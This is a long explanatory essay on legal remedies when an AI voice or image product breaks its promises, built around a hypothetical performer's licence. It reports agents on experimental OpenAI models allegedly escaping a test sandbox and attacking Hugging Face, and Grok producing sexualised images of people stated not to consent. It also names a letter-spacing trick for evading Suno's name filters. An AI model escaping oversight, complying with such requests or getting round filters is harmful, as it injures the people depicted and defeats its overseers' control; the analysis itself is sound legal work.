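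The notice period should start when the company first suspects a breach. Bridge and colleagues set 24 hours from discovery, with a fallback of 72 hours from confirmation, but a company could delay confirmation for weeks. Their definition of an AI security incident covers attacks and data leaks, so it might not include a subscriber who talks the app into a sexual scene. Vance's licence should name that event. Otherwise she would have to find the failures herself, as the publishers had to in the Concord case.

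The right to suspend lets Vance act as soon as the company skips a retest or fails to deliver the statistics, without proving how many breaches occurred. The company will want protection against an actor who uses suspension to demand more money, so the jointly appointed reviewer could decide within five days whether the company can use her voice again.

The schedule would still miss some breaches. If subscribers invent a euphemism that the auditor's judge doesn't recognise, the judge will count those conversations as clean. Without attestation, an engineer could switch the filter off for a few hours and leave no trace in the version records. The schedule doesn't cover someone who clones Vance's voice from a recording and runs it on a home computer. A subscriber might also save an explicit conversation that the judge missed and post it two years later, after the company had deleted its copy.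 It might then be impossible to tell whether the app had produced the recording or somebody had faked it.

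## What a licensor can recover after a breach

Suppose the audits work and Nora Vance learns of a breach within a day. A subscriber got the app to perform an explicit scene in her voice and posted four minutes of it online, and the company admits the recording is genuine. Her licence pays her $120,000 a year and contains a one-line promise that the app will never use her voice in sexual conversation. A children's publisher then cancels an audiobook series that would have earned her $250,000. She also spends $30,000 on lawyers and on a firm that asks websites to remove the recording.

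### What the contract gives her

The one-line promise works as a *warranty*, an assurance that something is or will be true. Because it turned out false, the company owes damages, however careful it was. Contract damages aim to put Vance where she would have been if the company had kept its promise, which here means $280,000. She has to prove the loss with reasonable certainty, and the company must have been able to foresee it when it signed. A cancellation letter that mentions the recording would help her a lot. Without one, the company could argue that the series was already in trouble.

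US courts seldom award contract damages for humiliation. They make exceptions for contracts where a breach is especially likely to cause serious distress, and Vance's lawyer would argue that this contract is one of them.

An indemnity would help Vance mainly with other people's claims against her. Many performers' contracts contain a morals clause, which lets the other side withdraw if the performer is involved in a scandal. If the publisher sued Vance under such a clause, the company would have to pay for her defence and any settlement. But an indemnity that covers only other people's claims would not cover her own lost income. The model agreement by Bridge and colleagues defines losses as claims, damages, fines, penalties, costs and expenses, including reasonable lawyers' fees. This definition does not list lost bookings, so Vance should add them.

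Other clauses can cut the payment sharply. A *liability cap* sets the most that one party can owe the other. Many contracts also exclude "indirect" or "consequential" losses, which would probably include the audiobook series. *Agreed damages*, which lawyers call liquidated damages, replace the whole calculation with a fixed sum. If Vance can prove every dollar of her loss, she would receive roughly this much:

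| Terms in the licence | Payment to Vance |
|---|---|
| No limit on liability | $280,000 |
| A cap of one year's licence fees | $120,000 |
| Agreed damages of $100,000 per breach | $100,000 |
| No liability for indirect losses | $30,000 |

The agreed sum looks poor here, but Vance would receive it even if no publisher had cancelled, without proving any loss or showing the company her accounts. A US court will enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to measure, but not if it is a penalty. For a performer with Vance's income, $100,000 is easy to defend as a reasonable estimate, but $10 million is not.

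Vance's right to end the licence may matter more than any of these payments. If subscribers who chose her voice bring in $2 million a year, losing the voice would cost the company far more than paying damages, and a cap on damages doesn't limit that loss. Vance would give up $120,000 a year. The licence has to let her end it after a single breach, because the general rule allows that only if the breach is serious, and the company would argue that this was one conversation among 120 million that year.

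Vance could also ask a court for an injunction. A US judge will usually want her to show why money would not be enough, which the publishers in the Concord case failed to do. Vance has a better argument, since a performer's reputation is hard to repair with money. But if her licence sets a price for each breach, the company may use that price as evidence that money is enough. A judge could easily supervise an order to stop using her voice, but an order to prevent sexual conversation would require the judge to consider all the arguments about wording and filters.

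An injunction against the company would not stop strangers who have already copied the recording from using it, and a court may act too late even against the original source. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) describes a well-known anime voice actor's lawsuit to make TikTok's operator remove more than 180 videos that used an AI clone of his voice. He lost because the account and the videos were already gone when the Tokyo District Court ruled on 30 September 2026. But the court accepted, for the first time in Japan, that commercial use of a person's voice without permission can infringe publicity rights.

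### What the company can recover from its supplier

A company that rents its model will want its supplier to share the cost of a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic, in their standard business terms from 2025, provided their services "as is" and limited their liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Both also agreed to defend customers against some claims that the service or its output infringed intellectual property rights. Neither promised that a model would avoid sexual conversation. A customer could argue that a performer's voice is a kind of intellectual property, but the supplier would dispute it, and the exceptions to the supplier's duty to defend might defeat the claim anyway.

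Buyers can ask for more. The template by Bridge and colleagues starts from terms that favour the customer, including a performance warranty. An attached schedule sets targets for availability, speed, accuracy, refusals and hallucinations (answers the model makes up), with service credits among the remedies. A credit is usually a discount on a later bill, which is fair compensation for a few hours of slow service but trivial next to Vance's $280,000. The schedule has no target for how often the model produces content that the customer has ruled out. The refusal target would probably be a maximum, which could give the supplier a reason to make the model more permissive. People from Caterpillar and Capital One also helped draft the template, and those companies have bargaining power with suppliers that a companion-app start-up lacks.

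Suppose the company pays its supplier $400,000 a year, and in June the supplier installs a new version that is easier to draw into role-play. The company's filter misses the scene in Vance's voice, and she claims $280,000 from the company. The company tries to recover the money from the supplier, but the supplier never promised anything about role-play, so the company pays the whole sum itself.

The gap grows if the company has licensed other voices. A trick that works on Vance's voice will probably work on all of them, because the same model writes every reply. With twenty performers and the same loss for each, the company would owe $5.6 million. Even if the supplier accepted blame, a cap of $400,000 would leave the company $5.2 million short. Supplier terms also commonly require the customer to cover claims about the customer's own app, so if Vance sued the supplier directly, the company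 might have to cover her claim.

The supplier's product may itself depend on a third party's model, which Bridge and colleagues call a "base foundation model". Then the app company has a contract with the supplier, the supplier has one with that model's developer, and each contract may have its own cap. Running an open-weight model removes these middlemen and gives the company control over updates, but leaves nobody to claim against. The MIT licence, under which Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, disclaims every warranty.

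The company can narrow the gap by promising Vance things it can do itself, such as running a filter and switching off the voice within an hour. If it also wants to promise "never", it should treat the difference between the two contracts as its own risk and set money aside for it.

### For and against "never"

The law allows the clause. As Holmes argued, a person can take on the risk of an event he doesn't control. Economists would add that the risk should fall on whoever can reduce it most cheaply. Here that is the company, which chooses the model, the instructions and the filter's threshold, and decides whether to offer romantic role-play at all, while Vance controls none of these.

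The clause can give the company a reason to install a stricter filter. Such a filter would cost $60,000 a year in cancelled subscriptions and prevent, on average, one public scandal a year like the one above. If the company owes Vance the full $280,000 for each scandal, installing the filter saves it money. It would not have this incentive if it had promised only to keep its present filter running. The clause is also cheap to enforce, because Vance can prove a breach without the filter's logs.

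The other terms in the licence can undo this effect. The stricter filter is still worth buying with the cap of $120,000, but if the licence excludes indirect losses, a scandal costs the company only $30,000 and the filter costs more than it saves. If the first breach uses up a cap that covers a whole year, later breaches that year cost the company nothing in damages.

Low detection rates also weaken the clause, but how much depends on what Vance objects to. If she cares only about lost bookings, she may not mind, because her publisher won't hear about the undetected conversations either. But if she objects to strangers using her voice for sex in private, the company pays for only a small fraction of the harm.

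Damages can replace the income from a cancelled contract, but they can't make people forget a recording of what the model said in the licensor's voice. A woman who reads bedtime stories for a living may not accept that risk for any amount of money. For her, a compensation clause is a poor substitute for a product that doesn't hold open-ended conversations in her voice.

A company that expects to break the promise can also treat the payments for breach as a running cost. If it expects to owe $20,000 a year, it may offer the licensor $100,000 for the licence instead of $120,000, so that she funds her own compensation. The companies most willing to sign may be those with the fewest assets, since they couldn't pay a large award anyway. An established company with a good filter and a cautious lawyer might refuse to promise "never" and lose the deal to one of them.

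A strict "never" also gives the company a reason not to look for breaches, because any it finds become evidence against it. Vance can reduce this problem by setting lower damages for breaches the company reports itself, for example $25,000 if it reports the breach within 24 hours and $100,000 if she discovers it first. She should also insist that no cap applies if the company deliberately turns the filter off.

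On balance, the clause is worth having if the company can pay and the licence lets the licensor recover the losses she fears. If a general liability cap and an exclusion elsewhere in the licence still apply to the clause, the word "never" gives her little more than a right to complain.

### Voice actors who were told "research purposes only"

Performers can also have claims that don't come from a contract. They can bring a publicity claim against a company that never signed anything, and it can cover injuries that contract damages usually leave out. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld an award to the singer Tom Waits over a radio advertisement that used an imitator. The jury had given Waits $100,000 for the market value of his services, $75,000 for harm to his career and reputation, $200,000 for injured feelings, and $2 million in punitive damages.

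The case closest to a broken AI voice licence is Lehrman v. Lovo, which two New York voice actors brought against a company that sells synthetic speech. *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025) sets out their account, which a judge must assume is true when a defendant asks for early dismissal. Both sold recordings to anonymous buyers on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. Linnea Sage's buyer told her in 2019 that the recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay internal. Paul Lehrman's buyer told him in 2020 that the recordings were for "research purposes only". When Lehrman asked for a guarantee, the buyer replied that nobody would use the scripts for anything else. Sage received $400 and Lehrman $1,200.

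The buyers were a Lovo co-founder and a Lovo employee, according to the actors. The actors found out by chance, when they heard a podcast with an artificial narrator that sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo was selling his voice as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". The actors believe that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice and may have been used in thousands of projects. Lovo told their lawyers that it had permission, that the two characters were unpopular, with "negligible" sales, and that it had removed them. The actors dispute that it removed them.

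The actors sued for breach of contract, fraud, false advertising, trademark and copyright infringement, and violations of New York's privacy and consumer laws, among other things. In July 2025 the judge let part of the case continue. Pollock Cohen (2025), the actors' law firm, says the surviving claims are all the breach of contract claims, the privacy and deceptive-practices claims under New York law, and one copyright claim. The judge also let the actors revise a second copyright claim.

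Oetken let the contract claims proceed because the chat messages contained everything a contract needs. The buyers offered money, the actors agreed on condition that the recordings be used only in limited ways, the buyers accepted, and both sides performed. Lovo objected that New York requires some contracts to be in writing, including those that cannot be performed within a year. Oetken agreed that the rule applied, because the restrictions on use had no end date, but he held that Lovo had not shown that the messages failed to meet it. Electronic messages can count as writing, and screen names can count as signatures if the sender means to be bound.

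This could matter to the performers who licensed their voices to Meta. If a manager told one of them that the assistant would never use her voice for explicit conversation, and nobody wrote it down, she might lose a case that Lehrman could win with a few lines of chat. Other states have similar rules with their own exceptions, so the outcome would depend heavily on which law governed the licence.

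The trademark claim failed for a reason that affects many performers. Trademark law protects signs that tell customers where a product comes from, and Oetken reasoned that the actors' voices were mainly the product itself. He compared them to photographs of Babe Ruth in a baseball calendar, which had shown buyers what was in the calendar, not who made it. He also worried that the actors' theory would let them sue a newcomer who naturally sounded like them. According to Rombo Magazine's *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (2026), Taylor Swift, Lionel Richie and the Backstreet Boys have nevertheless tried to register their voices as trademarks, and experts expect serious difficulties.

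For the misuse of a voice, the judge pointed instead to sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which he called "tailored to balance the unique interests at stake". They forbid using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. The judge did not decide whether Lovo had broken them or how much it would owe. If the actors win, the amount could depend on how it is calculated. Lovo claims its sales were negligible, so a share of the profits might be worth almost nothing, while a fair fee for a default voice in thousands of projects could be substantial.

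Unlike them, Vance consented to a synthetic version of her voice, so her publicity claim would depend on showing that explicit scenes fell outside that consent. This is another reason to list the permitted uses. She should also check how her licence words its cap, because a cap on "any claim arising out of this agreement" might apply to a publicity claim as well as a contractual one.

### Who uses the voice when a customer writes the prompt

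When Ford's advertising agency hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler, it was clear who had used her voice. With a generative product, the company trains the model and sells access, but a customer decides what to ask for. If only the customer "uses" the voice, performers can only sue thousands of customers with little money.

Several cases against Suno, whose software generates songs from written descriptions, raise this question. Jason Isbell, David Lowery and two other musicians filed a class action in Massachusetts on 31 August 2026. They never licensed anything to Suno, so they rely on publicity laws and Illinois's biometric privacy law. Isbell, Lowery and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes songs generated from prompts containing only a musician's name. The prompt "buddy guy" produced a blues song whose vocals, they allege, evoked Buddy Guy's tone and phrasing. The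 name of the saxophonist Ed Calle produced two Latin jazz songs titled "Ed Calle", each with a picture of a saxophone under palm trees.

Suno argues that a prompt is the user's act, according to The Tokyo Ticker. In its motion to dismiss, Suno compared a prompt to a producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", which it considers protected speech. Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*, also reports that, according to Suno, its software replaces an artist's name with general labels, such as "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock" for "Duran Duran". Suno also argues that federal copyright law leaves musical style free for everyone to use, and that state publicity laws can't restrict it.

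The musicians anticipated the argument about users, stating in their complaint that the case concerns "Suno's own conduct, not any act by a user". They argue that Suno used their identities when it built a system that responds to their names and sold access to it, before anybody typed a prompt. This theory would also answer the objection, which Anthropic raised against the music publishers, that the plaintiffs' own side prompted the outputs, because the test prompts would only reveal a feature that was already there.

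The musicians' examples vary in strength. Latin jazz with a saxophone fairly describes a genre, and a session band asked for "something like Ed Calle" would probably play much the same thing. Vocals that listeners take for Buddy Guy's would be much closer to the imitation of Midler. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports an allegation in the amended complaint that a prompt for Willie Colón produced trombone salsa with Colón's name in the lyrics, accent included. If Suno's software had reduced the name to a genre before writing the song, it is hard to see how the name got into the lyrics.

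Suno had told the press that it built "detection filters" to stop people from prompting with artists' names, but the musicians also allege that users can get past these filters by spacing out the letters, as in "t a y l o r s w i f t". Like the publishers in the Concord case, they cite the safeguard's gaps against the company that built it, and they accuse Suno of doing just enough to deny responsibility.

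Sixteen more artists and estates joined on 24 November, making twenty named plaintiffs. They come from additional states, which answers Suno's objection that the original four could not sue under the laws of states where they didn't live. The next day, the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss in light of the new complaint. The Tokyo Ticker interprets the denial as procedural because the motion addressed a complaint that no longer applied. Suno can make the same arguments again.

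The new complaint also challenges Suno's v6 model, which Suno says it trained only on licensed music. The musicians reply that a record label can license its recordings but not the performer's identity. Meta faced a similar division of rights when its assistant used Kristen Bell's voice, which Meta had paid for, to play a Disney princess. A deployer may therefore need permission from more than one rights holder.

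#### The Presley suit

Elvis Presley's rights holders sued Suno in California on 6 November 2026. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) reports that they submitted almost 50 recordings, some with a voice they call "readily identifiable" as Presley's. Rombo Magazine considers this case narrower and more concrete than Isbell's because a court can listen to the songs. Suno responded that it does "not allow prompts for specific artists' names and songs" and is always strengthening its guardrails (quoted in Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*).

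Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act partly settles who the user is. It makes a company liable for offering a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. Suno can argue that its primary purpose is to make new songs. A service that sold only a Presley voice could not make that argument, nor could an app that kept offering Vance's voice after her licence ended.

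Most of the money at stake in the Presley case may come from copyright. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that the owners of Presley's and Eminem's music rights, who sued separately, demand hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages. US copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, without proof of loss. The Presley complaint lists 859 works, including some that belong to other plaintiffs, so statutory damages for them could total at most about $129 million. The plaintiffs also want Suno to destroy unauthorised copies, including those in its datasets, and to hand over a full record of its training data.

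An actor with one licensed voice usually owns no such catalogue. Under Illinois's biometric law, she could recover a smaller fixed sum, $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a deliberate one, if a court accepts that measurements of her voice are a "voiceprint". The Isbell plaintiffs make that argument, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno*. Five thousand dollars would not compensate Vance for much, but the same award to each of 10,000 performers would total $50 million.

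#### The suits against Google and Meta

Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI systems or other voice-related technology. In late July 2026, both companies asked federal judges to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Since the allegation is about development, neither company can easily blame a customer's prompt. But the narrators face a difficulty too, because publicity law developed around performers whom audiences recognise. If a system learns from a thousand narrators and sounds like none of them, it is doubtful that the system has used any one narrator's identity.

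Blaming the subscriber would be a weak defence for the company in Vance's case. The company recorded her, built the synthetic voice, put her name on the menu and charges people to talk to the voice. The subscriber came up with the obscene scene, but the company's service produced it. The maker of a general voice-copying tool would have a much stronger defence if a subscriber used the tool on a clip of Vance's interview.

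### Passing the restriction on to subscribers

Deployers usually forbid misuse in their terms of service. Lovo, for example, warned customers not to use cloned voices to imitate celebrities except for personal entertainment. Vance's company could likewise ban subscribers from sexual role-play in her voice and promise her that it will enforce the ban.

A licensor should not expect to recover much after a breach. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley examined restrictions on how AI models may be used in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, first posted in late 2024. People regularly broke the restrictions, but Henderson and Lemley found that AI companies had done little beyond suspending accounts. No model creator had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce them.

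Henderson and Lemley suspect that AI companies would often lose if they sued over a breach of their licence terms. A copyright licence works because the owner can forbid copying and then permit it on conditions. They argue that model weights and outputs are largely not copyrightable, so there may be nothing to license. If a company relies on ordinary contract law instead, federal copyright law may override the claim. Henderson and Lemley see some benefit in this, since the same terms can discourage safety research and competition. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are unlawful.

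That argument applies less strongly to a licensed voice, because Vance has a legal right in her voice that doesn't depend on copyright. She could sue the subscriber who posted the recording, but she would first have to identify the person behind an anonymous account, who might be a student with no savings. The company could make the same claim but would gain little from suing a customer. Banning the account is quicker and cheaper, though the subscriber can open another one. If the company promises only to "prohibit" misuse, it can keep that promise just by adding a sentence to its terms, so Vance should ask for a duty to suspend offenders within a stated time.

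### Whether the company can pay

A start-up may be able to pay an award only up to its bank balance, so Vance will want to know what insurance it has. Ordinary business liability policies often cover "personal and advertising injury", which can include some privacy and likeness claims. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude such injury when it arises from generative AI. If the start-up's insurer adopts them, the start-up may have no cover for the kind of claim Vance would bring.

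Even without an AI exclusion, a liability policy may not cover a promise that a model will never do something. These policies commonly exclude obligations that a business takes on by contract and would not otherwise have. The insurer might pay if the company would owe Vance money under publicity law anyway, but it will probably refuse if the company owes her only because it promised a perfect outcome. A stronger contract may therefore include more uninsured obligations.

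In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a specialist policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. It covers losses when an AI product performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Such a policy suits a rate guarantee quite well, because the insurer can measure the product before setting a price. It would be less useful for a promise that the product will never write an explicit scene, since the product may already have been capable of writing one when it was assessed and be no worse now.

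Insurers also dislike losses that arrive together. A fire in one restaurant doesn't damage the others an insurer covers, but a new trick for making a popular model misbehave may work on every app that uses it, on the same weekend. Vance should therefore ask to read the policy and check its exclusions and whether she would share its limit with the company's other performers, since a certificate that lists only "$5 million of cover" doesn't include those details.

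If the company goes bankrupt, the licensor will be one of many creditors. US bankruptcy law generally stops creditors from suing the company or collecting debts from it while the case is under way, and secured lenders are normally paid before someone with a claim for damages. If ordinary creditors receive ten cents on the dollar, her $280,000 claim is worth $28,000.

The promises about her voice are also at risk because someone may want to buy the company's assets. Character.AI, which made character and companion chatbots, went bankrupt in 2026 and planned to auction its users' chat histories. In November, 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to block the sale, which included 2.1 million minors' accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026). US law restricts sales of personal data that conflict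 with the company's privacy policy, but a court can still approve such a sale after an independent review.

Vance's company would hold a similar store of private conversations, some of which it kept because her licence required it to preserve evidence of breaches. A buyer could acquire recordings of the scenes she wanted to prevent, and might also want the file that contains her synthetic voice. Licensors of patents and trademarks can often block a transfer to a buyer they haven't approved. Vance would have a good argument for the same treatment, but she would have to make it in bankruptcy court.

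Some precautions don't depend on the company having money. An outside custodian can hold the key that unlocks the voice file and refuse to release it to a new owner. The company can also pay part of the agreed damages into escrow when it signs, under terms that keep the money out of its estate if it fails. An escrow account of $100,000 would cover the agreed damages for one breach, and Vance could collect it without waiting behind the company's lenders.

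## Promises made to regulators

Nora Vance has to bargain for every power she holds over the company, including the audits, the payment for a breach and the right to suspend her voice. A public authority gets similar powers from statute and can use them on behalf of people who have no contract with the company. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the UK communications regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, under the Online Safety Act. In the worst cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. Companies must also answer its information requests accurately, completely and on time, and Ofcom warns that they can expect fines if they don't. The European Union's AI Office can inspect a company's premises, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*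 (2026).

An authority can also act on statements made outside a contract. US states forbid deceptive statements in trade, and an attorney general can usually sue over one without finding a customer who lost money. A blog post describing filters that don't exist may be illegal even if it gives Vance no grounds to sue.

These powers have limits. A regulator has to hear the company's side before it decides, which can take years. A fine normally goes to the government, so Vance would receive nothing if Ofcom fined her company.

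### Grok's image editor

Grok is a chatbot built into the social network X. Its developer, Elon Musk's xAI, is now part of SpaceX and calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. In December 2025, all Grok users got tools for generating and editing images. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), a stranger could take an ordinary photo from someone's post, have Grok sexualise it, and circulate the result on X.

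Around the new year, users did this on an enormous scale, mostly to women. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample, so "at least" makes it sound firmer than it is.

Governments reacted within days. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. Grok stopped letting non-paying users make or edit images, a change that Virginia's attorney general later said "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

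X made its main promise on 14 January, when it announced that it had introduced technological measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction also covered paying subscribers. X announced further limits in countries "where such content is illegal", without naming them. The same day, Musk posted that with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. To follow that rule, the system has to distinguish pictures of real people from pictures of imaginary ones.

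Ofcom called the changes a "welcome development" the next day but kept its investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. The European Commission said it would assess them carefully, and opened its own investigation on 26 January.

#### Nine reporters test the promise

Reuters tested the new limits and published the results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the details. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, gave the Grok chatbot photos of themselves and each other, fully clothed, and asked it to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They told Grok that the photos showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented.

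| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 | 29 |
| Share | 82% | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. One reporter said that a shy colleague had been abused as a child and "DEFINITELY doesn't consent", and Grok produced two pictures of him covered in oil and wearing a small bikini. It made more after being told that the colleague had seen the pictures and was crying.

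The second batch matters most because the first began on the day of the announcement, when X could say that engineers were still rolling out the changes. Two weeks later, it no longer had that excuse. The fall from 82% to 67% may reflect a real improvement, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten if the prompts were independent, and probably more often here because nine people wrote all of them. X and xAI did not explain whether they had changed anything between the batches, and xAI repeatedly replied to Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies".

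Refusals were also hard to interpret. Grok sometimes gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew a different person. It called the request inappropriate in only seven cases, so some of the other failures may have been accidental.

The reporters put the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Even 98 refusals out of 98 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, but the comparison is still damaging to xAI because it shows that a company could have blocked these requests with the technology of January 2026. The reporters used no code words or tricks, and in most requests they stated that there was no consent.

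#### The feed and the chatbot

X's measures had an effect in public. Reuters found that Grok's account on X was producing fewer sexualised images than before. The failures occurred in private conversations with the Grok chatbot. Virginia also says that people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website.

Read literally, X's main promise covered only "the Grok account", which posts in public, so the chatbot's output did not necessarily break it. But few people whose photos were on X would have known that Grok could be used in several ways and that the announcement applied to one of them. X fixed the problem in the public feed, where victims, journalists and regulators could easily check for the images.

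Reuters did not ask Grok for full nudity or explicit sex, and Grok did not produce either. The tests therefore show that Grok would produce degrading images of people on request, but not that it would produce images that violate intimate-image laws, many of which don't cover images of people in bikinis.

#### Eleven months later

| Authority | Started | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
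| Ofcom | 12 January | Open, with no provisional finding |
| European Commission | 26 January | Undecided |
| Virginia and Oregon | 23 November | Lawsuits just filed |

In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom therefore did not have to rely on X's word or on the press. Its investigation found a fault unrelated to the original scandal. Accounts that had not passed X's age checks could still see some of the pornography those checks were meant to block. X fixed this at once. In October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content, setting aside the child-protection duties for the time being without making a finding on them.

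UK law also covers X's feed better than the chatbot. An AI image that a user shares on X counts as user content, just as a photograph does. But Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom has warned this limits what it can do about standalone chatbots that make sexual deepfakes.

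The European case concerns what X told the Commission as well as what Grok did. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their own risks every year. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three reports. In one, X described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". A company that writes its own risk report can leave out the riskiest product, and the Commission has not yet ruled on whether X was allowed to omit Grok.

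Virginia and Oregon sued under consumer protection laws. Virginia calls X's January statements "false, deceptive or misleading". It also quotes Grok's published instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean someone is underage. SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool, that it had promptly tightened its protections, and that it reports offenders to the police. Some users did trade tricks for getting past Grok's limits, but Reuters's reporters used plain requests.

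The states want court orders as well as money. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000, so the totals depend on what counts as one violation. Oregon has asked the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic separately. Ten violations in Oregon would cost at most $250,000, a very small sum for SpaceX. Popular AI points out that an injunction could last longer than the dispute over penalties, and that the engineers' freedom would depend on its wording. Courts writing an injunction would face the same drafting problems as the parties to Vance's licence.

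### When the assurance itself is unlawful

Texas brought an early case of this kind against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records for their doctors. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that this figure and others like it were probably inaccurate and could have misled the hospitals that bought the product. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024.

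Pieces paid no penalty. For five years, if it advertises a measure of its software's accuracy, it must either disclose what the measure means and how it is calculated or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses.

The terms suit the problem well, because "less than one in 100,000" means nothing until somebody defines a severe hallucination and says who looked for them. A test that found no severe hallucinations would have had to cover about 300,000 summaries to support that rate, and Pieces would have needed a reliable way to detect them in every summary. A hospital could not have told from the advertisement whether Pieces had done any such testing.

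#### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Even industry-leading protections could fall short of what OpenAI told parents.

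California's suit, filed on 16 November, concerns promises about models that the public had never used. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that several OpenAI assurances were misleading:

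- OpenAI ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight.
- It monitored its models robustly.
- It tested them in sandboxes strong enough to keep them from causing damage outside.

OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. If so, "constant oversight" will be hard to defend. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of escape, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

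None of these assurances guaranteed an outcome. OpenAI had described its safeguards, which a careful lawyer would prefer to saying "our models will never attack anyone". Such a description is safer only if the safeguards work as described. Like someone whose photo is on X, Hugging Face could be harmed by a broken assurance without having been promised anything directly.

OpenAI responded publicly that it had improved safety since the summer, according to Wells (2026) in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. That claim may persuade a judge that a sweeping injunction is unnecessary, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI's earlier statements were true when it made them.

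The case also shows the practical limits of a power to demand documents. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state can ask a court to order OpenAI to produce more, but that takes time. Vance's auditor, with a contractual right to the logs, might see them sooner.

#### Why companies prefer vague assurances

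US courts generally treat vague praise as sales talk that no sensible buyer relies on. A company that calls its filter "robust" therefore faces less legal risk than one that claims the filter catches 99% of sexual replies, because a state can test the number. The law against deception may push deployers towards less informative claims.

Authorities can weaken this incentive by judging claims on the overall impression they give. A parent who reads that a chatbot is safe for teenagers will take that as a fairly definite claim, even without a figure. Another approach could follow the Pieces settlement, which lets the company keep advertising numbers if it shows how it got them. Vance's company could publish its monthly breach rate on those terms with little legal risk if it also published the sample size and the judge's error rates.

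### How statutes phrase the duty

Like Vance, legislators have to choose between three kinds of promise. They can ban an outcome, require reasonable measures against it, or require a company to remove the result after a complaint. Recent laws on intimate images use all three.

| Duty | Example | What the authority has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on an outcome | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(ba), if it stood alone | The system generated a prohibited image |
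| Reasonable measures | EU AI Act, Article 5(1a) | The system generates such images reproducibly, and its safeguards are inadequate |
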